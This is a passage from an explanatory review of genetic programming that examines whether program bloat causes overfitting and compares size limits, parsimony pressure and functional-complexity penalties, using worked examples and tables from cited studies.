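Sara Silva and Leonardo Vanneschi ran this test in 2009 on two problems from drug development. In *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (2009), the task is to predict a drug's oral bioavailability, the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream, from properties of its molecule. Both versions of equalisation ran without bloat and produced smaller programs than standard GP, "without compromising the generalization ability". If bloat were the main cause of overfitting, one would expect removing it to improve generalisation, but the paper's summary reports no such improvement.

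*Using operator equalisation for prediction of drug toxicity with genetic programming* (Silva and Vanneschi, 2009) gives more direct evidence. Silva and Vanneschi hypothesised that bloat might cause overfitting and keep GP from finding simpler, more general solutions. Both versions again ran without bloat, but the programs still overfitted. Silva and Vanneschi concluded that bloat and overfitting are independent.

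Their result shows that GP can overfit without bloat, but not that the two are independent. Bloat could still make overfitting worse when both are present, just as smoking causes lung cancer although some people who never smoked get it. Ruling that out would require comparing how much GP overfits with and without bloat, on several problems, when it fits the training data equally well.

### Putting numbers on both

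Such comparisons need measures of bloat and overfitting. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed one for each. Their measure of bloat at generation g compares the relative growth in average program size s with the relative fall in average training error e since the start of the run:

bloat(g) = [(s(g) − s(0)) / s(0)] ÷ [(e(0) − e(g)) / e(0)]

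A value of 1 means that size has grown by the same percentage as error has fallen. Larger values mean more growth for the same improvement, and a negative value usually means that programs became shorter while the fit improved.

The overfitting measure follows the best program of each generation, scored on both the training and the test data. It is zero if the test error is below the training error, or if the test error is the lowest so far. Otherwise it is the amount by which the gap between the two errors has widened since the generation b with the lowest test error:

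overfitting(g) = [test(g) − train(g)] − [test(b) − train(b)]

(Strictly, the formula uses the absolute size of each gap.) An invented run shows how the two measures work:

| Generation | Average size | Average training error | Bloat | Best program: training error | Best program: test error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | 1 | 22 | 26 | 0 |
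| 50 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 29 | 10 |

At generation 50, average program size has grown by 300% and average error has fallen by 60%, so bloat is 300/60 = 5. The gap between the best program's training and test errors is 14, compared with 4 at generation 20, when test error was lowest, so overfitting is 14 − 4 = 10. If average size had reached only 32 instead of 80, bloat would be 1, but overfitting would still be 10 because its formula does not include program size. One measure can therefore change without the other, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

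Kronberger found the bloat measure unstable when the starting fitness is close to zero, which can happen when fitness is a correlation, and changed the denominator to avoid this. Dabhi and Chaudhary object that the overfitting measure depends on how the analyst splits the data into training and test sets. This measure probably also overstates overfitting in long runs. The test error at generation b is the lowest of many noisy values and so is partly luck. The gap at that generation therefore tends to be too small, which makes later gaps look large by comparison.

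Vanneschi and colleagues tested the measures on a simple function of two variables and on two real regression problems, and called the results encouraging. They also tracked functional complexity, meaning how irregular a program's outputs are, which many researchers expected to explain overfitting better than size does. Gonçalves (2016) reports in *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* that the relation between this complexity, training fitness and overfitting was unclear.

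### Doubts about the bioavailability data

The bioavailability problem became a standard test for GP. Silva and Vanneschi (2012), in *Bloat free genetic programming*, credited GP with some of the best results ever achieved on it, but also reported unexpected behaviour related to overfitting.

Dick, Rimoni and Whigham (2015) found in *A Re-Examination of the Use of Genetic Programming* that some of the input variables contained no information and some records contradicted others. They then repeated the comparison between GP and other regression methods on many different splits into training and test data. The differences between methods disappeared, and typically none predicted better than using the training data's average value for every molecule.

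A single split can easily make two methods appear to differ. If a model's errors are normally distributed and each test set holds 100 molecules, the same model's root mean squared error varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 7%. Two methods tested on the same molecules share some of this random variation, but not all of it.

This badly weakens the 2009 finding that equalisation did not compromise generalisation on this problem, because if GP hardly generalised, there was little to compromise. The finding is also not evidence that removing bloat fails to help, because perhaps nothing would help on data with so little to learn. But none of this supports the idea that overfitting requires bloat. When the average is the best available prediction, any program that fits the training data more closely than the average does, but predicts new molecules worse, is overfitting, whatever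 its length.

The toxicity result stands for now, since the re-examination covered only bioavailability. But it comes from one difficult drug data set, which nobody seems to have re-examined in the same way. *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (Magessi, 2024) still included the bioavailability data among its eight data sets.

### Cause, predictor or precondition

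The claim that program size is linked to overfitting can mean that size causes overfitting, predicts it, or merely makes it possible, and the evidence is different for each.

Removing bloat did not remove most of the overfitting on the toxicity data, which suggests that growth in size is not the main cause, though it may still contribute. Gonçalves reviews experiments from 1995 to 2006 that penalised size, and their results conflict. They are also hard to interpret, because restricting size often makes the search worse at fitting the training data, as equalisation did in Kronberger's runs. Programs that fit the training data less closely usually overfit less, so a reduction in overfitting need not be due to the shorter programs.

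Program size is a poor predictor of overfitting. *Soft target and functional complexity reduction*, a 2021 study of ways to reduce overfitting in GP, found no correlation between the size of evolved models and their ability to generalise, and cites six earlier papers with similar findings. Those six are not fully independent, because Silva, Vanneschi or both co-wrote four of them. One of the other two is by Vladislavleva and colleagues, who evolved formulas for nine problems. According to Gonçalves, the formulas they selected for smoothness were larger than those they selected for compactness, yet had lower test error on all nine problems.

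Measures of a program's behaviour seem to predict overfitting better than its size does. In *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming*, Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2011) found a behavioural measure that tracked error on new data more closely than an earlier measure had. Magessi reports a correlation between functional complexity and overfitting.

The claim that size makes overfitting possible has better support. A tight size limit rules out a program that stores every training case. Nomura and colleagues interpret bloat as enlarging the set of models that the search considers, which may raise the risk of overfitting, and their bound loosens as the number of permitted structures grows. How much the risk rises depends on how many of the longer trees compute something new, and many do not.

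A program can memorise its training data without having many nodes. The formula sin(ω·x) has four nodes, including one constant. If the inputs are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some value of ω gives the sine any chosen pattern of positive and negative signs at those points, however many there are. The digits of ω encode the pattern, and a node count does not include them. A size limit can prevent this only if the precision of the constants is also limited.

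Specialists have moved towards the same view. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that early work on overfitting in GP focused on making models smaller, and that later research found generalisation to be more complicated. But no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2009 test on better data. A convincing version would run GP with and without bloat control on problems with a known amount of noise, use many splits of the data, and compare programs that fit their training data equally well.

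## How much do penalties and limits on program size help?

Program growth may not be the main cause of overfitting, but a size limit is easy to add, and nearly every GP system has one. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), a paper on shortening evolved formulas, lists hard limits, parsimony pressure (any rule that favours smaller programs during selection) and two-objective selection among the usual tools. These tools generally make programs smaller, but there is much less evidence that the smaller programs predict new data better.

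### Hard limits on depth and size

The oldest method sets a fixed limit on tree depth or size. If crossover or mutation produces a tree that exceeds the limit, the system discards it and, as Dabhi and Chaudhary describe, copies the better parent into the next generation instead.

When a system replaces each oversized child with a copy of its parent, it copies parents close to the limit more often, whatever their fitness, because they produce oversized children more often. Depth limits tend to fill the population with bushy trees whose branches nearly all reach the limit, and size limits tend to fill it with long, thin trees just under the limit. Systems can avoid this by giving oversized children the worst possible fitness or by repeating the crossover at other points.

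A depth limit alone allows very large trees. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) uses a common limit of 17, which lets a tree of two-argument functions have up to 262,143 nodes.

Dabhi and Chaudhary report a rule of thumb that the size limit should be 50 to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest possible solution. The formula x² + x + 1 takes seven nodes when written as 1 + (x + 1)·x, so the limit would be between 10 and 21. Adding a cosine that copies alternating noise brings the total to 14 nodes, which a limit of 10 would exclude but a limit of 21 would allow. On a real problem, nobody knows the size of the smallest solution in advance.

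A dynamic depth limit avoids some of this guesswork by starting low and rising only when a deeper tree beats the best tree found so far. Zăvoianu (2010), in *Towards Solution Parsimony in an Enhanced Genetic Programming Process*, combined such a limit with a routine that prunes branches from trees. On two industrial problems, one of them a blast furnace, solutions became 40% smaller on average with no loss of quality. But the limit also rises when a deeper tree wins by fitting noise, so it is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit.

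Hard limits on program size have the clearest theoretical support, because they reduce the number of permitted structures in the generalisation bound of Nomura and colleagues. A size penalty, also called parsimony pressure, forbids no trees, so strictly speaking it leaves the bound unchanged. Nomura and colleagues call it an "algorithmic proxy" for a smaller set of structures, since it moves the search towards small trees.

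### A charge for every node

Linear parsimony pressure reduces a program's fitness in proportion to its size. Program k competes with the score

f_sel(k) = f(k) − c · s(k)

where f(k) is its original fitness, s(k) its size, and c the parsimony coefficient, which the user chooses.

The table shows the scores of four candidates for four values of c on the 21 points from the worked run, where y = x² + x + 1 plus noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. Fitness is minus the mean squared error, so higher is better.

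| Formula | Nodes | Training error | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 1 | 0.490 | −0.491 | −0.500 | −0.540 | −0.690 |
| x + 1.37 | 3 | 0.124 | −0.127 | −0.154 | −0.274 | −0.724 |
| 1 + (x + 1)·x | 7 | 0.010 | −0.017 | −0.080 | −0.360 | −1.410 |
| 1 + (x + 1)·x + 0.1 cos(10πx) | 14 | 0 | −0.014 | −0.140 | −0.700 | −2.800 |

The formula that fits the noise scores best with c = 0.001, the true formula with c = 0.01, the straight line with c = 0.05, and the constant with c = 0.2.

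The true formula wins for any c between about 0.0014 and 0.028, which is easy to find by trial and error. However, the range depends on the noise and even on the units. Converting y from metres to centimetres makes every squared error 10,000 times larger and shifts the range to roughly 14 to 284. With c at 0.01, the noisy formula would then win.

Users therefore have to tune c for each problem. The recent *SymboLLM-FE*, for example, tried six values between 0.005 and 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. This is sensible, but it requires several runs and some data held back from training.

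A penalty that is too strong can also ruin the search. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, found that parsimony pressure often made average results worse, because some populations failed and their poor results hid the successes of the others. A population can fail by shrinking to single-leaf trees. Crossover between two single leaves can only produce another single leaf, so only mutation can build anything larger.

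Penalties with a better theoretical basis have the same problem. In *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026) used description length directly as the fitness in some runs. This score has no coefficient to tune, but the runs often converged early on formulas that were too simple. The score worked better for choosing among finished formulas.

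Most of these penalties also count nodes without simplifying the formula first, so x + x + x + x counts as seven nodes and the equivalent 4x counts as three.

### Size as a tie-breaker

Lexicographic parsimony pressure, which Luke and Panait introduced in 2002, does not need a coefficient. In a tournament, the program with the better fitness wins, and if two programs have exactly the same fitness, the smaller one wins.

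Ties are common in classification, where fitness is a count of errors. Gagné and colleagues used about 316 training records in their ionosphere runs, which allow only about 317 different error counts, so a population of 1,000 trees always contained ties. In symbolic regression, two formulas rarely have exactly the same error unless they compute the same function, so the rule does almost nothing.

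Bucketing creates ties by sorting programs into buckets by fitness and treating those in the same bucket as tied. Naik and Dabhi describe two versions. Direct bucketing divides the population into equal buckets, for example 100 buckets of ten. Ratio bucketing might put the worst half of the population into the first bucket, the worst half of the remainder into the next, and so on. The best programs are then in small buckets, so size is seldom used to choose between them.

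Without bucketing, lexicographic pressure cannot reject a program for fitting noise. The formula with the cosine has a lower training error than x² + x + 1, so it wins every comparison between the two, however long it is.

### Holding the average size on target

Covariant parsimony pressure recalculates the penalty coefficient c in every generation to keep the average program size where the user wants it. The formula for c follows from how selection changes average size.

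Suppose the system selects parents with probability proportional to fitness, as in the worked run. A program with fitness f then becomes a parent f/f̄ times on average, where f̄ is the mean fitness of the population. Subtree crossover makes some children larger and others smaller but leaves the average unchanged. The expected mean size in the next generation is therefore

mean(s · f) / f̄ = μ + Cov(s, f) / f̄

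where μ is the current mean size and Cov(s, f) = mean(s · f) − μ · f̄ is the covariance of size and fitness. It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter, so the average size grows exactly in that case.

With the penalty, f − c·s replaces f, and the covariance becomes Cov(s, f) − c · Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes. The expected change in size is zero when

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

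In a population of three programs with 10, 20 and 30 nodes and fitness 2, 5 and 5, the mean size is 20, the mean fitness is 4, the covariance of size and fitness is 10, and the variance of size is 66.7. Without a penalty, the expected mean size in the next generation is 22.5. The formula gives c = 10/66.7 = 0.15, and subtracting 0.15 per node changes the fitness values to 0.5, 2 and 0.5. The 20-node program now gets two thirds of the parent slots, the other two get one sixth each, and the expected mean size stays at 20.

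The same algebra allows for planned growth: to change the mean size by Δ nodes, the user sets c = (Cov(s, f) − Δ·f̄) / (Var(s) − Δ·μ). For growth of one node, c would be about 0.129 in the example. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, reported tight control of the average size, even when they let it grow in some phases of a run and forced it to shrink in others. With tournament selection the formula is only approximate, because tournaments depend on rank, not on the fitness values themselves.

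The method removes the need to choose c, but the user must choose a target size instead. It also controls only the average program size, so a program of average size that fits the noise has no disadvantage against others of that size. When smaller programs are fitter, c becomes negative, which rewards larger programs.

### Discarding large programs at random

The simpler Tarpeian method gives a random share W of the larger-than-average programs in each generation the worst possible fitness, without running them. If 400 of 1,000 programs are larger than average and W is 0.3, about 120 receive the worst fitness. This saves computing time because large programs are among the slowest to run. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the method requires no prior estimate of solution size, but that a high W discards too many large programs regardless of how good they are. Poli (2010) later applied the size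 equation to this method too, in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*.

Naik and Dabhi compared the Tarpeian method with both forms of bucketing and with double tournaments, in which the winners of fitness tournaments compete again on size. They used six known formulas, with 40 runs per setting, and favoured W = 0.4 or 0.5. For two of the formulas, they also list results for W = 0, that is, without the Tarpeian method. Compared with W = 0, the mean tree size for one formula fell only from 91.9 nodes to 88.1 at W = 0.4, and for the other it rose from 17.3 to 19.4 at W = 0.5.

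The Tarpeian results looked better on a problem with five variables, where trees had about 14 nodes at W = 0.5, against 33 to 35 under direct bucketing, and nearly the same fitness. But the Tarpeian figures for the fifth problem are identical to those for the first, which must be a mistake. Despite its title, the comparison reports only fitness and tree size, so it is not evidence about overfitting.

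### Error and size as separate goals

Two-objective selection compares programs on error and size separately instead of adding the two together. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front. In the table of four formulas, each larger formula has a lower error, so all four are on the front.

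Kronberger and colleagues used a version of NSGA-II, a common algorithm. It gives the Pareto front rank 1, removes it, gives the front of the remaining programs rank 2, and continues until every program has a rank. In a tournament, the program with the lowest rank wins, and ties go to the one with fewer close neighbours in error and size. The algorithm then merges parents and children, ranks them again and keeps the best, up to the size of the population.

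This can keep formulas that no linear penalty would ever choose. Suppose a five-node formula had an error of 0.10 in the example. It would be on the front, since it is smaller than the true formula and more accurate than the straight line. With a linear penalty, it would beat the line only if c were below 0.012 and the true formula only if c were above 0.045, so no value of c would select it. Such a formula may still be a useful parent during evolution.

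The user still has to decide which formula on the front to keep. If they choose the one with the lowest training error, they get the cosine formula, as with standard GP. Two-objective selection therefore needs another criterion, such as validation error or description length, to protect against overfitting.

### Four configurations on six data sets

The ionosphere and spam error rates quoted earlier for standard GP come from one of the more careful tests of size control on new data. In it, Gagné and colleagues compared four configurations, with 100 runs of each per data set:

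- The baseline minimised the error on all the training data, and the tree with the lowest training error was the result.
- In the validation configuration, 67% of the training data determined fitness. In each generation the system tested the Pareto front for error and size on the other 33%, and the tree with the lowest validation error became the final model.
- The parsimony configuration used all the training data for fitness, with lexicographic pressure in the tournaments.
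- The last configuration combined the validation set with lexicographic pressure.

The table shows the average error on the test records, and the average tree size for the two configurations with parsimony pressure.

| Data set (records) | Baseline | Validation | Parsimony | Both | Nodes, parsimony | Nodes, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (699) | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 22.0 | 6.5 |
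| Contraceptive choice (1,473) | 31.2% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 151.6 | 63.7 |
| Credit approval (1,000) | 29.3% | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.6% | 141.8 | 54.8 |
| Ionosphere (351) | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 84.4 | 41.6 |
| Diabetes (768) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.1% | 99.6 | 28.0 |
| Spam (4,601) | 13.6% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 141.3 | 109.3 |

On the breast cancer data, parsimony pressure and the tie-breaking rule together shrank the average tree from 83.4 nodes to 6.5, while the test error stayed at about 3.4%. Parsimony pressure alone shrank it to 22.0. On the credit data, the average tree shrank from 175.3 nodes to 141.8 with parsimony pressure alone and to 54.8 with both. The tie-breaking rule probably did more on the breast cancer data because good classifiers there misclassified only about ten training records, so many classifiers had the same score.

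Parsimony pressure alone hardly affected the test error. The error was lower than the baseline's on three data sets and higher on the other three, and both averaged 18.9% over all six. Gagné and colleagues found that no configuration was clearly the most accurate, but that the combined configuration gave more consistent test errors from run to run on four of the six data sets.

One explanation for these results is that many of the nodes in the baseline trees were surplus code with little effect on predictions.

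Another possibility is that the extra nodes did fit the training data more closely but did little harm. On the breast cancer data, the gap between training and test error fell from 1.7 percentage points in the baseline to 0.5 with both methods, because training error rose from 1.7% to 2.8%. Predictions on new records were no better. On the ionosphere data, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3, although test error was slightly higher. A smaller gap is therefore not enough to show that a countermeasure works.

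The experiment also tested only a mild form of parsimony pressure. Lexicographic pressure always prefers a tree that classifies even one more training record correctly, even if the tree does so by fitting noise. The combined configuration also evolved trees on only two thirds of the training data. Its test error held steady despite this, so the smaller trees might have helped a little, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of having less data.

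Even tree size is hard to interpret here, because a single leaf could hold a whole training record, which has 57 numbers in the spam data. A three-node tree could subtract a stored record from a new one and classify the new record by the sum of the differences. That tree contains far more information than a three-node tree in ordinary symbolic regression.

### Raising the pressure only when overfitting appears

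If a constant preference for small programs does little for accuracy, applying it only when overfitting starts might work better. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a way to do this.

In each generation, the system scores every program on both the training set and a validation set and computes the correlation between the two scores across the population. If the correlation is high, selecting on training error still favours good predictors, so the system lets the average program length grow. If the correlation is low, selection is mostly rewarding luck or a close fit to noise, so the system uses covariant parsimony pressure to reduce the average length.

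On two real data sets, the correlation worked as an indicator of overfitting, and the adaptive pressure reduced it. Kronberger had examined the same approach in his 2010 dissertation, along with one that prunes programs when overfitting appears.

The approach is attractive because it does not penalise long programs while they are still useful. The validation data affect only the length target for the whole population, which probably leaks much less information than using them to pick individual programs in every generation.

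However, the method assumes that controlling length reduces overfitting, and length predicted overfitting poorly in other experiments. The results also come from only two data sets. Overfitting may have fallen only because the programs fitted the training data less closely, as they did on the breast cancer data, so less overfitting is weaker evidence than a lower error on independent test data.

### When small programs predict worse

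Gagné and colleagues cite other experiments, from 1999 by Cavaretta and Chellapilla, in which solutions biased towards low complexity sometimes had higher error on new data. They also cite an argument by Pedro Domingos from the same year that simpler models are not always more robust, and they warn that too much emphasis on simplicity can keep a search from finding a more complex but more accurate model.

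In the example with four formulas, setting c = 0.05 selects the straight line x + 1.37. Its expected squared error on new points between −1 and 1 is about 0.100, compared with 0.010 for the true formula and 0.015 for the formula that copies the noise. A penalty that is too strong therefore does much more harm here than no penalty. Overfitting does more harm when the noise is large compared with the signal, which favours a stronger penalty.

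Programs of similar size can also differ greatly in how well they predict. In a 2026 comparison on 58 data sets, Zhang and colleagues tried minimising each of several measures of complexity. Two of the measures gave trees of similar size, but one led to much worse test performance than the other. They take this as a sign that generalisation depends more on reducing functional complexity than on making models smaller.

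Small programs are worth preferring even when they predict no better. Zăvoianu argues that an expert can check a model more easily if it is easier to interpret, which matters in a steel plant where engineers want to learn from the formula. Such checks may also catch some overfitting, because an engineer can question an unexplained cosine in a seven-term formula but would probably miss it in a formula with hundreds of nodes.

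Small programs also take less computation to evolve and run. Gagné and colleagues measured computing effort by counting every function and leaf that the system evaluated. On the breast cancer data, the count fell from 4.92 billion in the baseline to 0.72 billion with both methods, and over all six data sets the total fell by half. The same amount of computing could then cover more runs or a larger population.

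## Does penalising erratic predictions work better than penalising size?

The formulas sin(2x) and sin(9x) have the same number of nodes, but sin(9x) oscillates more than four times as fast. The sum 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x has far more nodes than either, but its graph is a straight line. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) use formulas like these in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing* to argue that size is a poor measure of complexity. Several groups have therefore tried penalising functional complexity, the irregularity of a formula's outputs, instead of size.

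The measures used to penalise erratic predictions perform very differently. In the largest comparison so far, on 58 data sets, the best one clearly improved on parsimony pressure (penalising size), but several others did worse than it, and sometimes worse than no penalty at all.

### Degrees and slopes

Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, measure a formula's complexity by the lowest degree of polynomial that follows it closely. The formula x from the eleven-point example has order 1. The formula that copied the noise, x + 0.1 cos(10πx), crosses the line y = x ten times between 0 and 1, so a polynomial needs degree at least ten to follow it closely.

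Their search uses this order and the numerical error as two competing objectives. Another version alternates between two pairs of objectives, error with order and error with size, and produced smooth, compact formulas. Selecting for a low order gave the lower test errors on nine problems mentioned earlier. However, Sambo and colleagues point out that the method requires formulas that can be differentiated twice, which rules out some evolved trees. Magessi adds that it can overestimate complexity and is hard to extend to several variables.

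Slope-based complexity, which Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva proposed in 2010, needs no derivatives. The computer sorts the training points by one input variable, joins the formula's outputs with straight segments, and compares the slopes s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on of neighbouring segments. In the version that Magessi uses, the complexity for that variable is

(|s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂| + …) / (n − 2)

where n is the number of training points. The total is the sum over all variables that the formula uses. For the formula x every slope is 1, so the complexity is 0. For the cosine formula the slopes alternate between −1 and 3, so it is 4.

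This works well for one variable but badly for several. For example, the plane x₁ + x₂ has outputs 0, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.3 at the points (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 1). With the points sorted by x₁, the slopes between neighbours are 11, −9 and 11. This gives a complexity of 20, five times that of the cosine formula, although a plane does not bend. The zigzag comes entirely from x₂, which changes from point to point while the slopes are calculated only along x₁.

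The graph-based complexity of Castelli and colleagues avoids this by using all variables at once. It counts how often the formula gives very different outputs for two training points whose inputs are close together. The user has to decide what counts as close. A measure from a 2021 study removes that choice by correlating the distances between all pairs of inputs with the distances between the corresponding outputs. Selection favours formulas with a high input/output distance correlation, which is 1 for the formula x and 0.86 for the cosine formula.

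The evidence on slope-based complexity is mixed. In 2011, Trujillo, Silva and colleagues tested it alongside a measure based on how rough the function is at each point, in *An Empirical Study of Functional Complexity as an Indicator of Overfitting*. Both were poor indicators of overfitting, although the roughness measure might help in extreme cases.

The original 2010 experiments, in which the link with overfitting was also unclear, used the measure only as a diagnostic for the best program of each generation. Magessi made it part of selection in two ways. The first was a double tournament, in which two groups of four programs compete on error and the less complex of the two winners becomes a parent. The second compares two programs on both error and complexity and prefers the one that is better on both. If neither is, a program wins when its gain on one makes up for its loss on the other.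 If that does not settle it, the less complex program wins.

The experiments covered eight data sets, each randomly split 30 times into 70% training and 30% test data. Both methods had a significantly smaller gap between test and training error than standard GP on seven of the eight. Test errors were lower on most data sets, but slightly higher on a concrete-strength data set where standard GP hardly overfitted. The evolved formulas used fewer variables but were not always shorter, since the double tournament gave smaller trees than standard GP on only five data sets.

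The significance tests covered only the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself. One of the eight problems uses the bioavailability data, on which Dick and colleagues found that no method typically predicted better than the average. Magessi's rank correlations between complexity and the training-test gap (0.72 to 0.92) are probably too high because they pool the best programs from every generation. Complexity and the gap both tend to rise during a run, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

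### Large outputs and flexible models

Tikhonov regularisation penalises the size of a formula's outputs or of their derivatives. Magessi describes a 2006 version that applies the penalty only once the error has fallen below a threshold, so that the population can stay diverse early in the run.

The choice of derivative matters a great deal in the eleven-point example. The second derivative of the cosine formula is about 99 or −99 at every point, against 0 for the formula x, so a penalty on it would easily reject the cosine. A penalty on the first derivative couldn't distinguish the two formulas, because the cosine has its peaks and troughs at the eleven points and both derivatives are exactly 1 there. A zero-order penalty uses the outputs themselves, and the mean squared output is 0.350 for x and 0.369 for the cosine formula. These differ by about 5%, and any formula that fits the data would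 incur most of the penalty.

Both of the 58-data-set studies used zero-order regularisation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* justifies this choice because it takes little computation and because earlier work found no significant difference between the orders. The variance of the outputs, which Azad and Ryan used in 2011, has a similar weakness, since it is 0.100 for x and 0.110 for the cosine formula. Sambo and colleagues note that a straight line can have a larger variance than a sine wave, though they also report that the method improved generalisation.

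Qi Chen, Mengjie Zhang and Bing Xue took their measures, including the VC dimension, from statistical learning theory. Nobody can calculate the VC dimension exactly for most evolved formulas, so they estimated it by experiment, from how far the error rates on two independent data sets of equal size can diverge. Their fitness function was a bound on the generalisation error that combines the training error with the estimated VC dimension, an approach known as structural risk minimisation. A later version varies the number of experiments with the size of the data sets to get a more accurate estimate.

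Their other measure was Rademacher complexity, the ability to match random labels. Magessi explains that their method squeezes each formula's outputs into the range from −1 to 1 and computes their correlation with random labels on selected training points. The result is a second objective beside training error. Sambo and colleagues report that both methods gave smaller models that generalised better than standard GP's, but that the VC estimate takes a lot of computing and the Rademacher method has a parameter that is slow to tune.

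### Sharpness: perturbing every part of the tree

Sharpness is how much a small change to a model increases its error. The idea comes from neural networks, where researchers add small random changes to the weights. If a model's error rises steeply under such changes, its good fit probably depends on a delicate balance between its parts, which may not hold on new data.

A GP tree has no clear equivalent of weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* therefore disturbs the outputs of every subtree, including the leaves. If a subtree gives the output ψ(x), the next node up receives

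ψ(x) · (1 + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

In the experiments σ was 0.3, so a typical disturbance was about 30% of the output. For training point i with target yᵢ, prediction ŷᵢ and disturbed prediction ỹᵢₖ in round k, the sharpness is

Sᵢ = maxₖ [(ỹᵢₖ − yᵢ)² − (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

and the sharpness of the model is the average of Sᵢ over all training points. There are ten rounds. If the target is 1.1, the prediction 1.0 and the worst disturbed prediction 0.8, then the squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and Sᵢ is 0.08.

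The method belongs to evolutionary feature construction, in which each candidate consists of several small trees and a linear regression combines their outputs. A comparison on a diabetes data set illustrates how sharpness can detect overfitting that size cannot. One model used all sums of three variables as features, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the other used all products of three, such as x₁·x₂·x₃, so both had the same number of features of the same size. The products fitted the training data better but predicted the test data worse, and their training error was far more sensitive to disturbance.

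The product of the three variables is more sensitive to disturbance than their sum. If each variable equals 1 and is disturbed by 30%, the sum is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.52, or 17% of its value, while the product is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.54, or 54%.

The paper takes its theoretical support from a bound for neural networks that includes sharpness as one term. It proves that disturbing the weights of a network layer is equivalent to disturbing the layer's inputs in proportion to their size. GP trees are not made of weighted sums, so for them the link is only an analogy.

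The measure also depends on how a feature is written. The features x and x + 1 are interchangeable in a linear regression, because the intercept can absorb the 1. But disturbing that 1 by 30% adds noise to x + 1 that x does not have, so x + 1 looks sharper. Weight penalties have a similar problem with θx and x/θ.

### The vicinal Jensen gap

Zhang and colleagues start from a different idea, which is to test a formula on artificial points near the real ones. One way to make such a point is to add a small random step ε to an input and keep its target. The squared error at the new point then satisfies

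(yᵢ − f(xᵢ + ε))² ≤ 2·(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + 2·(f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + ε))²

The first term on the right is the ordinary training error. The second is a squared finite difference, which measures how much the output changes over a small step. This second term can be used as a penalty by itself.

The other way is mixup, which blends two training points. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the blended input is λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and the blended target is λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ. The error at the blended point is the sum of three parts: λ times the error at point i, (1 − λ) times the error at point j, and

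λ·f(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)·f(xⱼ) − f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ)

This last part is the Jensen gap, the vertical distance between the curve and a straight line joining two points on it. The square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares, so the squared error at the blended point is at most three times the sum of the two squared training errors and the squared Jensen gap. The gap does not depend on the targets, so it measures only the formula's shape.

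The table shows both penalties applied to the eleven noisy points. The finite difference uses a step of 0.1, and the Jensen gap uses λ = ½ and points 0.2 apart.

| Formula | Training error | Mean squared finite difference | Squared Jensen gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| x + 0.1 cos(10πx) | 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

Both penalties are larger for the cosine formula than for x. But the finite difference also penalises x for its slope, which is real. Adding this penalty to the training error lowers the slope of the best straight line from 1 to 0.91, and giving it ten times the weight lowers the slope to 0.5. With the Jensen gap, the slope stays at 1 however strong the penalty is.

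The Jensen gap does penalise true curves, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two points. For the formula x², the squared gap is 0.0001 when the points are 0.2 apart. For the points 0 and 1 it is 0.0625, which is more than the cosine formula's 0.04 for the same points. The method should therefore mostly blend neighbouring points, which is why the gap is called vicinal.

The algorithm draws a point's blending partners at random with a probability proportional to exp(−0.5·(yᵢ − yⱼ)²), so points with similar targets are the most likely partners, even if their inputs are far apart. For example, given the points (1, 1), (2, 5) and (3, 1), it may blend the first and the last and then penalise a formula for correctly rising to 5 in between. To prevent this, Extra Trees, a model made of many randomised decision trees, predicts the value at each blended point. If the prediction is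 too far from the straight line between the two original points, the algorithm discards the blended point and tries another. This check improved test results on six data sets and worsened them on two.

Each training point gets ten partners, with λ usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The largest of the ten squared gaps counts, and the penalty V is the average of these maxima over all training points. The final model is the one with the lowest value of

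cross-validation error + τ · V

where τ is 1, or 10 if the data look noisy. The algorithm treats the data as noisy if Extra Trees reach a cross-validated R² below 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than the average. A low R² can also mean that the relation is complicated and the data are few, in which case a τ of 10 is too strict. Still, the adjustment led to significantly better test results on 12 data sets and worse results on one.

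### The comparison on 58 data sets

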